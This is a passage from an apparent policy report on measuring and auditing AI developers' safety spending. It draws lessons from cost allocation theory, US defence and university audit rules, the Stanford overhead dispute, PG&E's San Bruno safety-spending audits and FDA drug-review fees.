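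### Teams that serve more than one department

Many staff costs raise the same difficulty. Suppose $20 million of the safety staff cost pays for an evaluation team that tests each new model before release. Safety reviewers use the results to decide whether the model is too dangerous, and product managers use them to decide whether it is ready to sell. The company tags staff by department, and the team belongs to the safety department.

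The company then moves the team to the product department, which this ledger counts under capability. The same people run the same tests, but safety's staff cost falls from $50 million to $30 million. With joint work excluded and overhead allocated in proportion to staff cost, the safety total falls from $110 million to $78 million, or from 11 to 7.8 percent of research cost. The drop is larger than the team's own cost because the allocation rule adds 60 cents of overhead to each dollar of staff cost. A developer that wanted a higher figure could instead move a $20 million capability team into the safety department, which would raise the share from 11 to 14.2 percent.

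Rutherford describes a similar accident with lawyers. Two divisions of a company get legal advice from a head-office solicitor, and a third employs its own legal staff. The solicitor's pay is a shared cost, while the third division is charged directly for its own lawyers' pay, even though all of them do legal work for the divisions.

Tagging by task instead of department removes part of the problem. If the evaluators spend some days writing a report on weapons risks and others preparing demonstrations for customers, their timesheets can separate the two. Rutherford compares such cases to a single invoice for two parts that different divisions use. The company can divide the bill without a formula because each part has its own price. But a test whose results serve both purposes is joint work, whichever department the team belongs to. If it is tagged that way, moving the team doesn't change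 the total. The developer must still decide whether to count joint work at all, as Anthropic had to do with dual-use work when it published figures on its compute.

Work can also change purpose after the company has paid for it. Suppose safety researchers spend $6 million on an interpretability tool, which shows what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. They build it to look for signs of deception. Six months later, the training team spends $500,000 adapting it to find out why a new model keeps failing at long programming tasks.

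The company could leave the $6 million under safety or charge the training team for part of it. The training team's incremental cost is $500,000, but building such a tool from scratch might have cost that team almost as much as it cost the safety researchers. Rutherford shows that accountants treat shared research as a common cost when headquarters pays for it, and as a question of internal prices when one division pays and bills the others. He regards these as the same problem. The simplest policy is to leave past spending under its original tag and give new uses new tags. An auditor can check this easily, but a company could tag a tool's development as safety work while already planning to use the tool in training.

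A security engineer raises a different question, because her work could count as either safety or overhead. She protects the company's model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, from theft. This reduces a danger to the public, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. Suppose her team costs $10 million and the company includes it in overhead. If the company relabels the team as safety staff, overhead falls to $140 million and the safety share rises from 8.75 to 9.7 percent, with joint work excluded and overhead allocated in proportion to compute. An auditor could not tell which label is right from her timesheet, even if it were accurate to the minute.

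### A separate line for joint work

The developer could publish joint costs as a separate category instead of dividing them. Its research spending would then be 8 percent safety, 60 percent capability, 17 percent joint and 15 percent overhead. An auditor could check all four figures, and a reader could see that direct safety cost is between 8 and 25 percent, depending on how much of the joint cost belongs to safety.

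This is the more honest presentation, but readers may mistake the 8 percent for what safety costs the company. Rutherford gives an example of a group with three divisions, one of which appears to contribute £5,000 towards £100,000 of shared costs. But closing that division would raise the group's profit by £15,000, because the shared costs would fall to £80,000. In the invented ledger, abandoning safety would save the $80 million of direct cost, the $20 million that the safety result added to the joint run, and some joint staff time and overhead.

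A separate line also gives the developer somewhere to put doubtful work. If a run counts as "joint" whenever it might make a model safer, most capability training could qualify, and the developer could announce that three-quarters of its research contributes to safety. The definition would need to be stricter, for example by requiring that the run's proposal name a safety result and that someone test for it afterwards.

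Rutherford also considers a fuller version that shows what each purpose would cost alone and the effect of combining them. The joint run would appear as $70 million for safety, $100 million for capability and a saving of $50 million. Two purposes need a manageable three figures, but the number roughly doubles with every purpose added, because each combination may have its own saving. Three purposes need 7, five need 31 and ten need 1,023.

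### Reporting a range

Thomas defined an allocation's range of ambiguity as how much the amount can vary with the choice of method. For safety's part of the joint run, the range is $50 million, from $20 million to $70 million. Rutherford shows how serious the ambiguity is by dividing the range by the lowest amount, which here gives 250 percent. The joint run would fail a rule he considers, which would let companies publish an allocated figure only if this ratio is below 10 percent.

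For the company as a whole, a range is more useful. If the $50 million of joint staff cost divides in the same proportions as the joint compute, safety's share of research cost runs from 12.1 percent (incremental cost, with overhead allocated by compute) to 22.7 percent (stand-alone cost, with overhead allocated by staff). The Shapley value then gives 16.25 or 18.5 percent, depending on the overhead base. The original four shares ran from 8.75 to 31 percent, so using incremental cost as the floor and stand-alone cost as the ceiling cuts the spread by about half.

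The range is still wide, and a press office would presumably quote the top of it. British telecoms regulation has used floors and ceilings of this kind, and Oxera cites a complaint from the industry body UKCTA that in one dispute the range was "so wide as to become effectively completely meaningless". The safety and capability shares must also add up to the run's $120 million cost, so a developer that allocates $70 million to safety can allocate only $50 million to capability. If it told the public it had spent $70 million on safety and its investors that it had spent $100 million on capability, it would have allocated $170 million for a $120 million run.

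The more serious weakness is that both ends of the range depend on runs that never took place. If the developer estimates that a safety-only run would have cost $90 million instead of $70 million, the top of the range rises by $20 million, and there is no invoice to check the estimate against. Rutherford sees this kind of speculation as a problem for auditors. A developer could reduce the problem by recording its estimates for both separate runs before the joint run starts, when its engineers are comparing the options anyway. An auditor could then test the estimates against small trial runs. If the developer also published all three figures ($70 million, $100 million and $120 million), readers could apply whichever split suited their question.

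## Timesheets and overhead rates in US federal research contracts

The US government has audited staff time and overhead for decades because it reimburses many defence contractors and universities for the cost of their work. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the taxpayer pays for every hour that an employee charges to the wrong project, so the contract gives the government the right to examine the contractor's books.

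The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) does most of this work for defence contracts. Its auditors give special attention to companies that have both cost-reimbursement contracts and fixed-price or commercial work. A fixed-price job earns the same revenue however many hours it takes, so the company gains by charging some of those hours to a contract where the government reimburses them. DCAA (2025) notes in its audit manual that a company with only one kind of contract has relatively little incentive to do this. An AI developer that has promised a minimum level of safety spending has an incentive like the mixed company's, because it gains whenever capability hours are tagged as safety work.

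### Daily timesheets and floor checks

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) is more concerned about staff time than about most other costs, because there is no supplier's invoice or physical object to check it against. In an older guide for contractors, DCAA says employees should record their own hours every day, using a list of project numbers and descriptions. At the end of the period, the employee certifies the timesheet and the supervisor co-signs it. Supervisors may not fill in a timesheet for an employee unless the employee is travelling or on long leave, and supervisors who have to meet a contract's budget should not be able to enter time charges at all. If an employee corrects an entry, the system keeps the original charge, the new charge and the employee's agreement to the change. The nature of the work determines the charge code, so employees may not switch to another project's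 code when their own project runs out of money.

Employees must also record every hour they work, including unpaid ones. Suppose the research engineer from the first section, who earns $6,000 a week, spends 40 hours on deception tests and 20 on training software. If she records only the 40 hours of tests, the safety cost centre is charged her full $6,000. If she records all 60, each hour costs $100 and the centre is charged $4,000. Payroll records would not reveal the missing 20 hours, because her salary is the same either way.

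DCAA tests these records with floor checks, which are unannounced visits to the workplace. Auditors check whether employees are at work, whether they are doing the job their classification describes, and whether they are charging the right code. Where the risk of false charges is high, auditors instead interview employees about their recent timesheets. A company representative attends but is not allowed to coach employees or interpret their answers.

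Auditors have to make these checks during the work or soon after. DCAA has found that long delays make labour audits less effective, partly because people forget what they did. An auditor who did not make the checks that year can still compare an employee's job title with the work the contract called for, or ask the government's contracting officer for other evidence. If that is not enough, the auditor may have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. An accountant who arrived in 2027 to audit four years of safety staff hours at an AI developer would have the same problem, though the compute logs would have lasted better than the engineers' memories.

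The audit manual also describes where to look for fraud, such as in journal entries and other unusual adjustments, and in charges moved elsewhere when a project is about to exceed its budget. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a batch of compute jobs retagged as safety work in the week before a reporting deadline.

A floor check could confirm that an engineer who charged time to SAFE-2.1 was running a deception test that afternoon, but the auditor would still need a definition to decide whether the test was safety work or product quality control. In defence work, that definition is in the contract's statement of work, which both sides have signed. Auditors also could not use a floor check to question the AI agents that now do some of the work engineers once logged as their own time.

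### Consistent treatment and shared costs

Larger defence contractors must also follow the *Cost Accounting Standards* (1992), a set of federal rules on how to assign costs to contracts. Under Standard 401, a contractor has to report costs using the same practices it used to estimate them in its bid. A similar rule for AI pledges would make a company choose its counting method when it made the pledge.

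Standard 402 prevents double counting. If a contractor incurs costs for the same purpose in similar circumstances, it must treat them all as direct costs or all as overhead. DCAA's guide gives the example of a contract that needs three firefighters at a fixed post beside flammable materials, in a plant that already has a fire crew. The contractor may charge the cost of the three directly to the contract. It may also charge the contract a share of the plant crew's cost, but only if the two groups consistently serve different purposes and the cost of the three never enters the overhead pool.

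The same problem could arise with an AI developer's security engineers. If the developer tagged the engineers guarding its safety cluster as safety staff and left the others in overhead, the safety cost centre would be charged for its own engineers' pay plus a share of the other engineers' pay. Under Standard 402, the developer would have to show that the two groups did different jobs or classify their pay the same way.

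Contractors describe these choices in a Disclosure Statement, which they must amend before changing any of the choices. In the invented ledger, moving the security team from overhead to safety raised safety's share by about one percentage point. A contractor could still make such a change, but an auditor could see when it happened.

Standard 418 limits the choice of overhead formula by requiring a contractor to have a written policy and to group its overhead into homogeneous pools. A pool is homogeneous if all its significant activities relate to projects in a similar way, or if dividing their costs separately would give nearly the same result. The invented developer's single $150 million pool would probably fail this test, because it combines the cluster technicians with the finance office.

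For most cost pools, contractors should measure how much of the resource each project consumed. If that is impractical, they can measure the output each project received or, failing that, use a substitute that varies with the service. Chip-hours measure consumption directly, so a developer under this rule would have trouble defending a decision to divide its technicians' pay among projects by headcount. Pools that consist largely of the cost of supervising staff follow a separate rule, which normally requires allocation by labour hours or labour cost.

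Standard 418 also covers services that benefit two projects at once. In one of its illustrations, the manager of one contract has a trip planned on the company aircraft, and the manager of a second contract joins the flight. Dividing the cost of the flight between the two contracts complies with the standard, even though the second passenger presumably added very little cost. By the same reasoning, safety work should be charged more than the incremental cost it adds to a joint training run. But the standard requires only that the split be in "reasonable proportion" to benefit or cause. Most people would accept an even split between two passengers, but a training run has no obvious unit for dividing the cost.

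The government and the contractor may agree on a special allocation when the normal formula would clearly misstate how much a project benefits from a pool. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes the allocation depend on negotiation.

### Effort reports at universities

For decades, university researchers filed effort reports certifying what percentage of their working time went to each grant. They have rarely kept daily timesheets. A professor might certify 50 percent for teaching, 30 percent for one grant and 20 percent for another. The percentages add up to 100 whether she works 40 hours a week or 60, so the reports don't have to account for unpaid overtime, but auditors have no record of hours to check.

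These certifications carry legal risk because the False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who bills it falsely. According to the Department of Justice's *Northwestern University Will Pay $5.5 Million to Resolve False Claims Act* (2003), the government alleged that Northwestern had overstated in grant applications how much of their time its researchers could devote to the work, and had knowingly broken requirements that they devote a specified percentage. The case began with a lawsuit by Richard Schwiderski, a former employee of the university's research office, who received $907,500 of the settlement. In 2004 Johns Hopkins paid $2.6 million and Harvard $3.3 million to settle complaints over research grants. None of the three universities admitted liability.

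The settlement described in the Department of Justice's *Yale University to Pay $7.6 Million to Resolve False Claims Act* (2008) shows why researchers might misreport. Yale did not pay its researchers an academic salary over the summer, so they earned only what they charged to grants. Some allegedly certified that they had spent 100 percent of their summer effort on federal grants while doing significant unrelated work. Others allegedly moved unrelated costs onto grants that were about to expire, because the university would have had to return unspent money.

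Yale paid $3.8 million in damages and another $3.8 million in penalties, and it too admitted no liability. The damages were about 0.13 percent of the nearly $3 billion in federal grants it had received over the period. Because the damages were negotiated, the true error rate could have been higher or lower.

A ring-fence on safety compute could create the same temptation as an expiring grant. If unused chip-hours lapsed at the end of each quarter, a safety team might let other teams run jobs under its tag in the final week, perhaps to protect its next allocation. An auditor would therefore want to examine that week's safety-tagged jobs first.

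Even an honest researcher may struggle to say accurately what percentage of their time went to each grant. A professor who discusses an experiment with a doctoral student for an hour may be teaching and working on two grants at the same time. The National Science Foundation's Office of Inspector General (NSF OIG) found significant weaknesses in the documentation, certification and accuracy of effort reports supporting about $33 million of salaries. In its audit at George Mason University, NSF OIG lists the standard objections to effort reports: effort is hard to measure, the reports provide limited control, and the systems can be expensive to run.

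George Mason was one of four universities that tried an alternative called payroll certification. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of universities and federal agencies, had developed the system. The lead researcher on a project periodically reviews the salaries the university has charged to it and confirms that they are reasonable for the work done. No one has to certify a percentage of anyone's total effort. The White House budget office asked the inspectors general of NSF and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to audit the pilots, according to the HHS inspector general's report *The University of California-Irvine's Pilot Payroll Certification System*.

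HHS OIG's *The University of California at Riverside's Pilot Payroll Certification System* concluded that the new system did not provide accountability over payroll charges to federal awards. But the auditors also found that Riverside's earlier effort reports had sometimes lacked the information needed to confirm that the university had charged salaries to the right grants. NSF OIG cautioned that results would depend on how each university had implemented its pilot, so the Riverside audit is weak evidence against payroll certification in general.

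The auditors obtained accounting ledgers from all four universities and planned to test statistical samples of transactions. According to *HHS & NSF Audits of FDP Payroll Certification Pilots*, slides from COGR, an association of research universities, they could verify that the list of transactions was complete and accurate at every university except Irvine. A sample from an incomplete list can't support a conclusion about the whole payroll. An AI developer's job log would need the same completeness check before anyone sampled individual tags.

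New federal grant rules took effect in December 2014, before this work had settled the matter. The current rule on salaries, 2 CFR 200.430, requires records that accurately reflect the work performed and internal controls that give reasonable assurance that the charges are correct. Budget estimates made before the work is done are not sufficient support alone. The rule does not require a precise division between teaching, research and administration at universities, where they often mix.

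The rules set no frequency for certifying the records. In *Information for Prospective New Awardees*, NSF explains that quarterly certification requires organisations to recall work over a long period, while daily certification could overburden supervisors and staff. AI researchers who move between safety and capability projects are probably more like professors than factory workers in this respect. A developer could reduce reliance on memory by showing each engineer her compute jobs and code changes when she fills in her weekly timesheet.

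### Stanford's overhead

Universities also charge the government for overhead, such as libraries, electricity and administration. The charge is a percentage of a grant's direct costs, after certain exclusions. At Stanford the rate rose from 58 percent in 1980 to 74 percent in 1990, when a project with $100,000 of eligible direct costs brought the university another $74,000.

In September 1990 Paul Biddle, who oversaw Stanford's research contracts for the Office of Naval Research, alleged that up to a third of the $600 million Stanford received for overhead in the 1980s might be overbilling. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Says Stanford Overbilled U.S. but Rejects $200-Million Estimate*, the office's inspector general called Biddle's calculations "primarily judgmental and speculative". The inspector general thought the government had probably overpaid, but could not estimate by how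 much. John Dingell, the congressman leading a separate investigation, replied that the Navy had rejected the figure without auditing a single account.

Socolar (1991), in *Federally Sponsored Research*, testified for the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, that Stanford had included depreciation on athletic equipment, primarily the yacht Victoria, in its overhead. The yacht got most of the public attention, but the overhead also included the administrative costs of a shopping centre Stanford owned, and flowers, silverware and cedar closet liners for the president's house. GAO identified $3.6 million of unallowable or inappropriate costs in the overhead pools, of which the government had paid almost $1 million. Stanford refunded $924,517 in May 1991, according to Stanford University News Service's *Stanford gives government check, report on audit cooperation*, but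 maintained that $533,238 of this had been allowable.

Far more money depended on the allocation formulas. Stanford and the naval research office had about 90 active agreements, called memoranda of understanding, on how to divide particular costs. Some rested on special studies Stanford had done to justify departing from the government's default method. In its library study, Stanford assigned the cost of buying and preparing books only to its own users, arguing that it bought the books for them. GAO thought outside readers should bear part of the cost because they used the books too. In 1988, Stanford used the study to charge research over $7 million more in library costs than the $5.2 million the default method would have allowed.

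Another study divided the cost of electricity, gas, steam and chilled water among 660 buildings. Only 18 of them had meters, and Stanford chose 10 of those, mostly research buildings, to represent the whole campus. The study added $4.1 million to research costs in 1988, compared with the default method. The naval research office had approved both studies without the audit and legal review that its regulations required. An engineer from the office had looked at the sample of buildings, but he told GAO his main concern was whether it included enough research space.

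An AI developer could easily make the same mistake as the utility study. If it measured how engineers used ten clusters that mainly ran safety experiments and applied the result to its whole fleet, its safety total would be far too high. An auditor who only checked the arithmetic would miss the error, because the arithmetic would be correct.

In April 1991 the Navy cancelled the memoranda and cut Stanford's provisional overhead rate from 70 to 55.5 percent, according to Stanford University News Service's *Stanford's provisional indirect cost recovery rate set at 55.5%* (1991). Stanford estimated that each percentage point was worth about $1.25 million, which puts the cut at about $18 million a year. Its president, Donald Kennedy, stressed that the final rate would depend on an audit.

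The dispute ended in October 1994. Stanford paid $1.2 million for the years 1981 to 1992 and dropped its claims that the government had underpaid it in the last two of those years. The government stated that it had no claim for fraud or misrepresentation and accepted that the memoranda had been valid and binding. According to Stanford University News Service (1994), up to 30 government auditors had worked on the books at one time, and the university had spent more than $25 million on outside accountants and consultants. Biddle's lawsuit, which the Department of Justice had declined to join, was still pending.

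The $1.2 million is 0.6 percent of the $200 million that Biddle's allegation implied, but the settlement doesn't show that Stanford had divided its library costs correctly. Once the government accepted the memoranda as binding, Stanford only had to show that it had followed them. The library split had no true value that auditors could check it against, like the allocations that Thomas called impossible to verify or falsify. They might have rejected it in 1981 because the study behind it was poor, but by 1994 the government had been paying under it for years.

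GAO's *Federally Sponsored Research* (1992) reported deficiencies similar to Stanford's at Harvard Medical School, MIT and Berkeley. Some involved costs that outside auditors or government agencies had already reviewed without objecting.

### Caps and the FAIR proposal

In October 1991 the government capped the administrative part of universities' overhead at 26 percent of direct costs. GAO's *University Research* (1995) found that the cap directly affected 69 of the 140 universities it surveyed and saved about $104 million a year. The government no longer had to decide whether a university's claim of 35 percent was accurate, because it would pay only 26 percent.

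The average overall rate across 118 universities still rose, from 48.8 percent in 1986 to 50.5 percent in 1995. The cap cut the administrative part by 1.7 points in 1993, but the uncapped part, for buildings and other facilities, grew by 4.3 points over the whole period. Universities may have needed more expensive laboratories, but a cap on one category also gives an organisation a reason to classify costs under another. Limiting the overhead that a developer could add to its safety total would likewise give it a reason to relabel overhead as direct safety work.

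In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced a flat overhead rate of 15 percent on all its grants to universities, including existing ones. A university with a negotiated rate of 50 percent would have received $15,000 for overhead on a grant with $100,000 of direct costs, instead of $50,000. States, universities and medical associations sued, and a federal judge in Massachusetts temporarily blocked the cap within days and permanently blocked it in April. An appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026. For years, Congress had used NIH's annual spending laws to forbid the agency from changing how it paid overhead. The Department of Energy, NSF and the Department of Defense announced similar caps in 2025, and federal judges blocked those as well.

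A flat overhead rate is easy to audit because the auditor only has to check the direct costs and multiply them by the rate, but it doesn't show the payer what the overhead cost. In 2025 a coalition of university and research associations proposed the opposite approach, called Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR). FAIR would itemise much of what is now overhead, such as a project's use of specialised facilities and its regulatory compliance work, in that project's own budget. A smaller overhead category would remain for the general running of the institution.

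An AI developer could do something similar by having cluster technicians and security engineers tag the hours they spend on particular projects. That would leave fewer hours to divide by formula and argue over, but it would cost money. In 1991 Stanford expected a first round of detailed cost studies to cost $3 million to $5 million, plus $2 million a year for updates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stanford Assailed Over Bid to Bill U.S. for Study*. FAIR's approach would also not help divide a joint training run, because the log already traces the run to a single job.

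### Access, rules and penalties at an AI developer

When a contractor fails to hand over documents for an audit of its price proposal, DCAA sends a written request to a senior manager with a deadline of no more than a week. If the contractor misses that deadline without a good explanation, the auditor formally notifies the government officials concerned that the contractor has denied access. By contrast, when five senators asked OpenAI in 2024 what percentage of its compute it was dedicating to safety, the company's reply did not say how much it was using, and the senators had no contract under which to demand a figure.

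Outsiders generally have no right to see an AI developer's timesheets or job logs. Federal agencies buy AI services, but buying a finished commercial product rarely gives a customer access to the seller's costs. The government could audit Stanford's library because it was refunding part of the cost, whereas a chatbot subscriber pays a fixed price whatever the developer spends on safety.

Observers also lack cost rules that apply to every developer. The federal rules allowed a four-year dispute over Stanford's overhead, but they contained a default method that GAO could use to calculate how much the library study had added. Without a default for safety spending, a reader can criticise a developer's formula but can't say how far it departs from normal practice. Even a crude default, such as charging joint training runs at incremental cost, would allow that comparison.

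Penalties are harder to transfer. The False Claims Act applies to false claims for federal money, and a developer that overstates its safety share in a blog post has made no such claim. Employees also face different incentives. Schwiderski received $907,500 for bringing the case against Northwestern, while the people who described the Superalignment team's compute to Fortune feared losing their equity.

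A government or foundation that paid a developer to do safety research could write all of these protections into the grant, including daily timesheets, a definition of eligible work, unannounced audits and the right to reclaim money spent on anything else. The funder could then audit the project, but it still couldn't work out what share of the developer's total spending went to safety, because the contract wouldn't cover most of that spending. The developer could also charge its existing safety researchers to the grant and spend the money it saved on capability work.

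## Safety money at Pacific Gas and Electric and drug-review fees at the FDA

Accurate timesheets do not stop an organisation from spending safety money on something else. At Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, the state regulator now relies on refunds of some unspent money and on yearly comparisons of plans with results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines in the US, can use the fees that drug companies pay for reviews only if ordinary government funding for the same work stays above a minimum.

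### The San Bruno audit

On 9 September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people, injuring 66 and destroying 38 homes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds for safety went to utility execs’ pay instead, PUC president says* (2015), PG&E got approval in 2007 to spend $5 million of its customers' money on replacing a high-risk section of the pipeline north of the blast site, but never did the work.

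The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides how much PG&E may charge, based on forecasts of what the company's work will cost. PG&E can then move much of the money between programmes. It already had labels for safety work at the time of the explosion. Horner explained in an internal PG&E email, *L132 Expenditures in last GT&S Rate Case* (2010), that the company sorted capital projects into standard categories, two of which covered any pipeline safety and reliability work.

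The consultancy Overland audited PG&E's gas transmission spending for the CPUC, comparing what PG&E spent each year from 1997 to 2010 with what the CPUC had approved. *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (Harpster, 2012), given by the audit's project manager, explains the method. Overland left out customer accounts, sales and administration because they include no pipeline safety work. The remaining operating costs covered general pipeline and storage operations as well as safety, so the audit measured safety spending only indirectly.

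Overland first found that PG&E had underspent by $39.2 million on operations and $95.4 million on capital projects. Nalder (2012) reported this in *PG&E Diverted Safety Money for Profits, Bonuses* as more than $100 million diverted to other purposes, including shareholder profits and executive bonuses. PG&E's expert, Matthew O'Loughlin, reached the opposite conclusion. Overland accepted several of his corrections, which slightly increased its estimate of the shortfall.

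| $ million, 1997–2010 | Spent, per Overland | Approved, per Overland | Difference, per Overland | Approved, per O'Loughlin | Difference, per O'Loughlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 981.1 | 1,021.0 | −39.9 | 973.8 | +19 |
| Capital projects | 1,616.5 | 1,733.1 | −116.7 | 1,355.0 | +262 |

The two sides agreed to the dollar on what PG&E had spent on capital projects and disagreed only about what the CPUC had approved. Between 2008 and 2010 PG&E spent $610 million, which was 8 percent less than Overland's figure for the approved amount and 82 percent more than O'Loughlin's. Both sides had to reconstruct the approved amounts from old working papers. The settlement for 1997 to 2002, for example, listed the prices PG&E could charge for each service but gave no overall revenue figure. The base for OpenAI's compute pledge could be disputed in the same way.

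Part of the dispute over operating costs was about which costs to count. O'Loughlin counted $22 million that PG&E had spent responding to the San Bruno explosion. Harpster excluded it because the company had incurred the cost by breaking safety rules. An AI developer's ledger would need a rule for such costs. Otherwise a developer that released a dangerous model could report the money it spent dealing with the consequences as safety spending.

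Brattle, the consultancy that prepared PG&E's analysis, maintains in its summary, *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, that the company spent at least the approved amounts. PG&E (2011) had earlier made a similar claim about more of its business, reporting that it spent $1,009 million more than approved on operating costs from 2003 to 2009. It then made several changes to the analysis, including to how it allocated administrative costs, which increased the reported overspending by $32 million.

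I find Overland's account more convincing on one point, because both sides agreed that the pipeline business was unusually profitable.

PG&E's return on equity averaged 14.3 percent by Overland's calculation and 14.6 percent by O'Loughlin's, while the CPUC had authorised 10.6 to 11.4 percent. O'Loughlin put the surplus revenue at $479.5 million. Harpster replied that higher sales explained only $244 million of it, which is hard to reconcile with heavy overspending.

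Neither side could trace specific safety funds to specific bonuses. Overland also audited PG&E's local gas lines, and Claims Journal's *Audit Reveals California Utility Didn’t Spend $50M for Safety* (2013) reported that the consultants could not say exactly how the company had used the money. PG&E disputed some of the findings and said it had recently spent more on improvements than it received from customers.

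In April 2015 the CPUC penalised PG&E $1.6 billion for the explosion, as ABC30's *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion* reported. Picker (2015), in *Decision Different of President Picker*, had proposed cutting the fine from $950 million to $300 million and setting aside $850 million for safety work. An order to spend money on safety penalises a company only if the company would not have spent that money anyway.

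### Accounts that return unspent money

A balancing account tracks the difference between what customers pay for a purpose and what the utility spends on it. Suppose customers pay $100 million for tree-trimming near power lines. Under a one-way account, a utility that spends $80 million returns the remaining $20 million to customers, but a utility that spends $120 million has to find the extra $20 million elsewhere. A two-way account also returns unspent money, but it lets the utility recover overspending from customers. PG&E has a two-way account for major emergencies because nobody can forecast storms accurately.

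A one-way account removes the profit from skipping safety work, but its effect depends on how broadly the regulator defines the account's purpose and over what period it measures spending. PG&E's wildfire account covers many programmes, and money left over from one goes to the others before customers get a refund. PG&E manages its tree-trimming account against a four-year cap, so low spending in one year does not necessarily lead to a refund that year.

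An AI developer could adopt a version of this for compute. If its safety teams left 400,000 reserved chip-hours unused at the end of a quarter, the developer could give those hours to outside safety researchers instead of to its product teams. The developer would then gain nothing by refusing its own safety teams' requests.

### Comparing the money with the work

The CPUC also began reporting on what happened to approved safety money. In an early report on PG&E's 2014 budget, the CPUC said that people contesting a utility's next request would be able to see how it had spent the money approved last time. PG&E now files a Risk Spending Accountability Report every year, comparing approved with actual spending and, where possible, planned with completed units of work. It must explain large differences, which for operating costs means more than $10 million, or more than $5 million if the difference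 also exceeds 20 percent. It must also explain any difference of more than 20 percent in the amount of work.

The CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025) found that PG&E had spent $15.8 billion, 15.4 percent more than the $13.7 billion approved. But it spent 27.3 percent less than approved on operating its gas transmission and storage business, the part of the company that Overland had audited, and this shortfall is not visible in the company-wide total.

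Individual programmes varied far more.

| Programme, 2024 | Approved ($m) | Spent ($m) | Difference | PG&E's main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing worn overhead wires | 46.9 | 4.9 | −89% | Moved money to more urgent work |
| Emergency preparedness | 196.5 | 41.1 | −79% | Recorded much of the work under new codes |
| Routine emergency repairs | 197.2 | 137.9 | −30% | Milder weather than expected |
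| Replacing other overhead equipment | 144.9 | 252.2 | +74% | Higher cost per unit |
| Treating corrosion on exposed gas pipes | 0.3 | 9.5 | +2,894% | More jobs, and harder ones |

The wires are the most worrying case. The Public Advocates Office, which represents customers at the CPUC, calculated that PG&E had underspent by $101 million over five years on replacing them. In 2024 the company also overspent by about $220 million on emergency replacements, including those of failed wires. The office argued that neglecting the planned work had caused some of the emergencies. PG&E replied that it manages its electricity network as a whole and relies on inspections to limit the risk.

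CPUC staff asked PG&E how much money it had moved from the wires programme to each of the other programmes, but PG&E did not give amounts. The staff wrote that without those amounts they could not verify whether the underspending was prudent. The company's codes recorded what each programme had spent, but the regulator also needed a record of transfers between budgets.

The emergency preparedness figure is much less alarming, because PG&E created a new category for wildfire work after submitting its budget and moved several activities into it. That category had $97 million of spending and no approved budget. At the regulator's request, PG&E supplied a table matching the old codes to the new ones, and CPUC staff asked for an updated table in future reports. An AI developer that reorganised its safety tags halfway through a pledge should have to supply a similar table.

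Counts of completed work can also mislead. PG&E had budgeted for five corrosion jobs and completed 23, but 12 of the 23 appeared in the count because the company had changed an accounting rule. It had treated recoating a pipe as a capital project only if the work covered at least 100 feet, and it lowered that threshold to 40 feet.

### Spending the budget without lowering the risk

A company can spend its whole safety budget, or much more, without doing the planned amount of work. PG&E spent 74 percent more than approved on replacing overhead equipment such as crossarms and transformers. Each unit cost $14,149 instead of the approved $7,415. Dividing the totals by these unit costs implies that PG&E completed about 17,800 units, about 9 percent fewer than the roughly 19,500 that the approved budget would have covered.

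Low spending can also mean that less work was needed. PG&E sets some power lines to switch off faster when they detect a hazard, which helps prevent wildfires but causes outages that crews must investigate. In 2024 there were fewer of these outages than forecast, and the programme cost $108.7 million less than planned. Forcing PG&E to spend that money on more patrols would have achieved little.

Strict budgets can also block useful work. The CPUC refused to fund a programme to protect gas equipment from excessive pressure because it did not think the benefits justified the cost. PG&E considered excessive pressure one of its highest safety risks and spent $22 million on the programme anyway, using money from elsewhere in the company. It could not have done so if every other programme's budget had been fully ring-fenced.

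An AI developer could report the work it completed as well as the money it spent. Suppose it budgets 4 million chip-hours for 200 tests of dangerous behaviour, then uses them all but completes only 90 tests. A reader would at least know to ask why. The developer might have found that each test needed more computation to be reliable, or it might have wasted the compute. Even if it completed all 200, they could have been easy tests that no model was likely to fail.

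The quality of these reports also depends on whether anyone checks them. PG&E had to correct several tables after CPUC staff asked questions. Ava Community Energy's *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026), a critique from a public electricity supplier, argues that the CPUC does not regularly audit whether utilities spend approved money as authorised, despite laws requiring it. The CPUC does audit some of the restricted money. Its *Pacific Gas & Electric Company Balancing Accounts* (2026), published in June, covers the 2024 accounts.

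### What drug-review fees can pay for

Congress introduced drug-review fees in 1992 to speed up drug approvals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, the law allowed the FDA to use the fees only for activities necessary to review drugs, and required them to be "in addition to" existing funding.

The FDA's drug-review fees can pay for reviewing applications, inspecting factories before approval and monitoring the safety of approved drugs, but not for reviewing generic drugs. They cover the review of a drug's initial advertising before launch, but not of its advertising after marketing begins. A definition of AI safety work could draw similar lines, for example by including tests of a model before release and excluding routine quality checks afterwards.

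Employees in the FDA's review centres record their time by activity, so that drug-review fees pay only for the share of their salaries that corresponds to eligible work. When a contract serves several fee programmes, the drug fees can pay no more than drug review's share of the benefit. According to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the agency spent $1,360 million of fees and $399 million of ordinary government funding on the programme in the year ending in September 2025. The programme supported the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff.

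Unspent fees remain available for drug review in later years, which avoids the kind of rush to spend expiring money that was alleged in the Yale case. To stop the reserve from growing indefinitely, the law requires the FDA to lower its next fees if the reserve exceeds 14 weeks of operating costs.

### The baseline test

The FDA can collect and spend the fees each year only if three conditions are met. Congress must specify the fee amount in a spending law. The agency's total ordinary funding for salaries and expenses must be at least its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. The FDA must also spend a minimum amount of ordinary funding on drug review.

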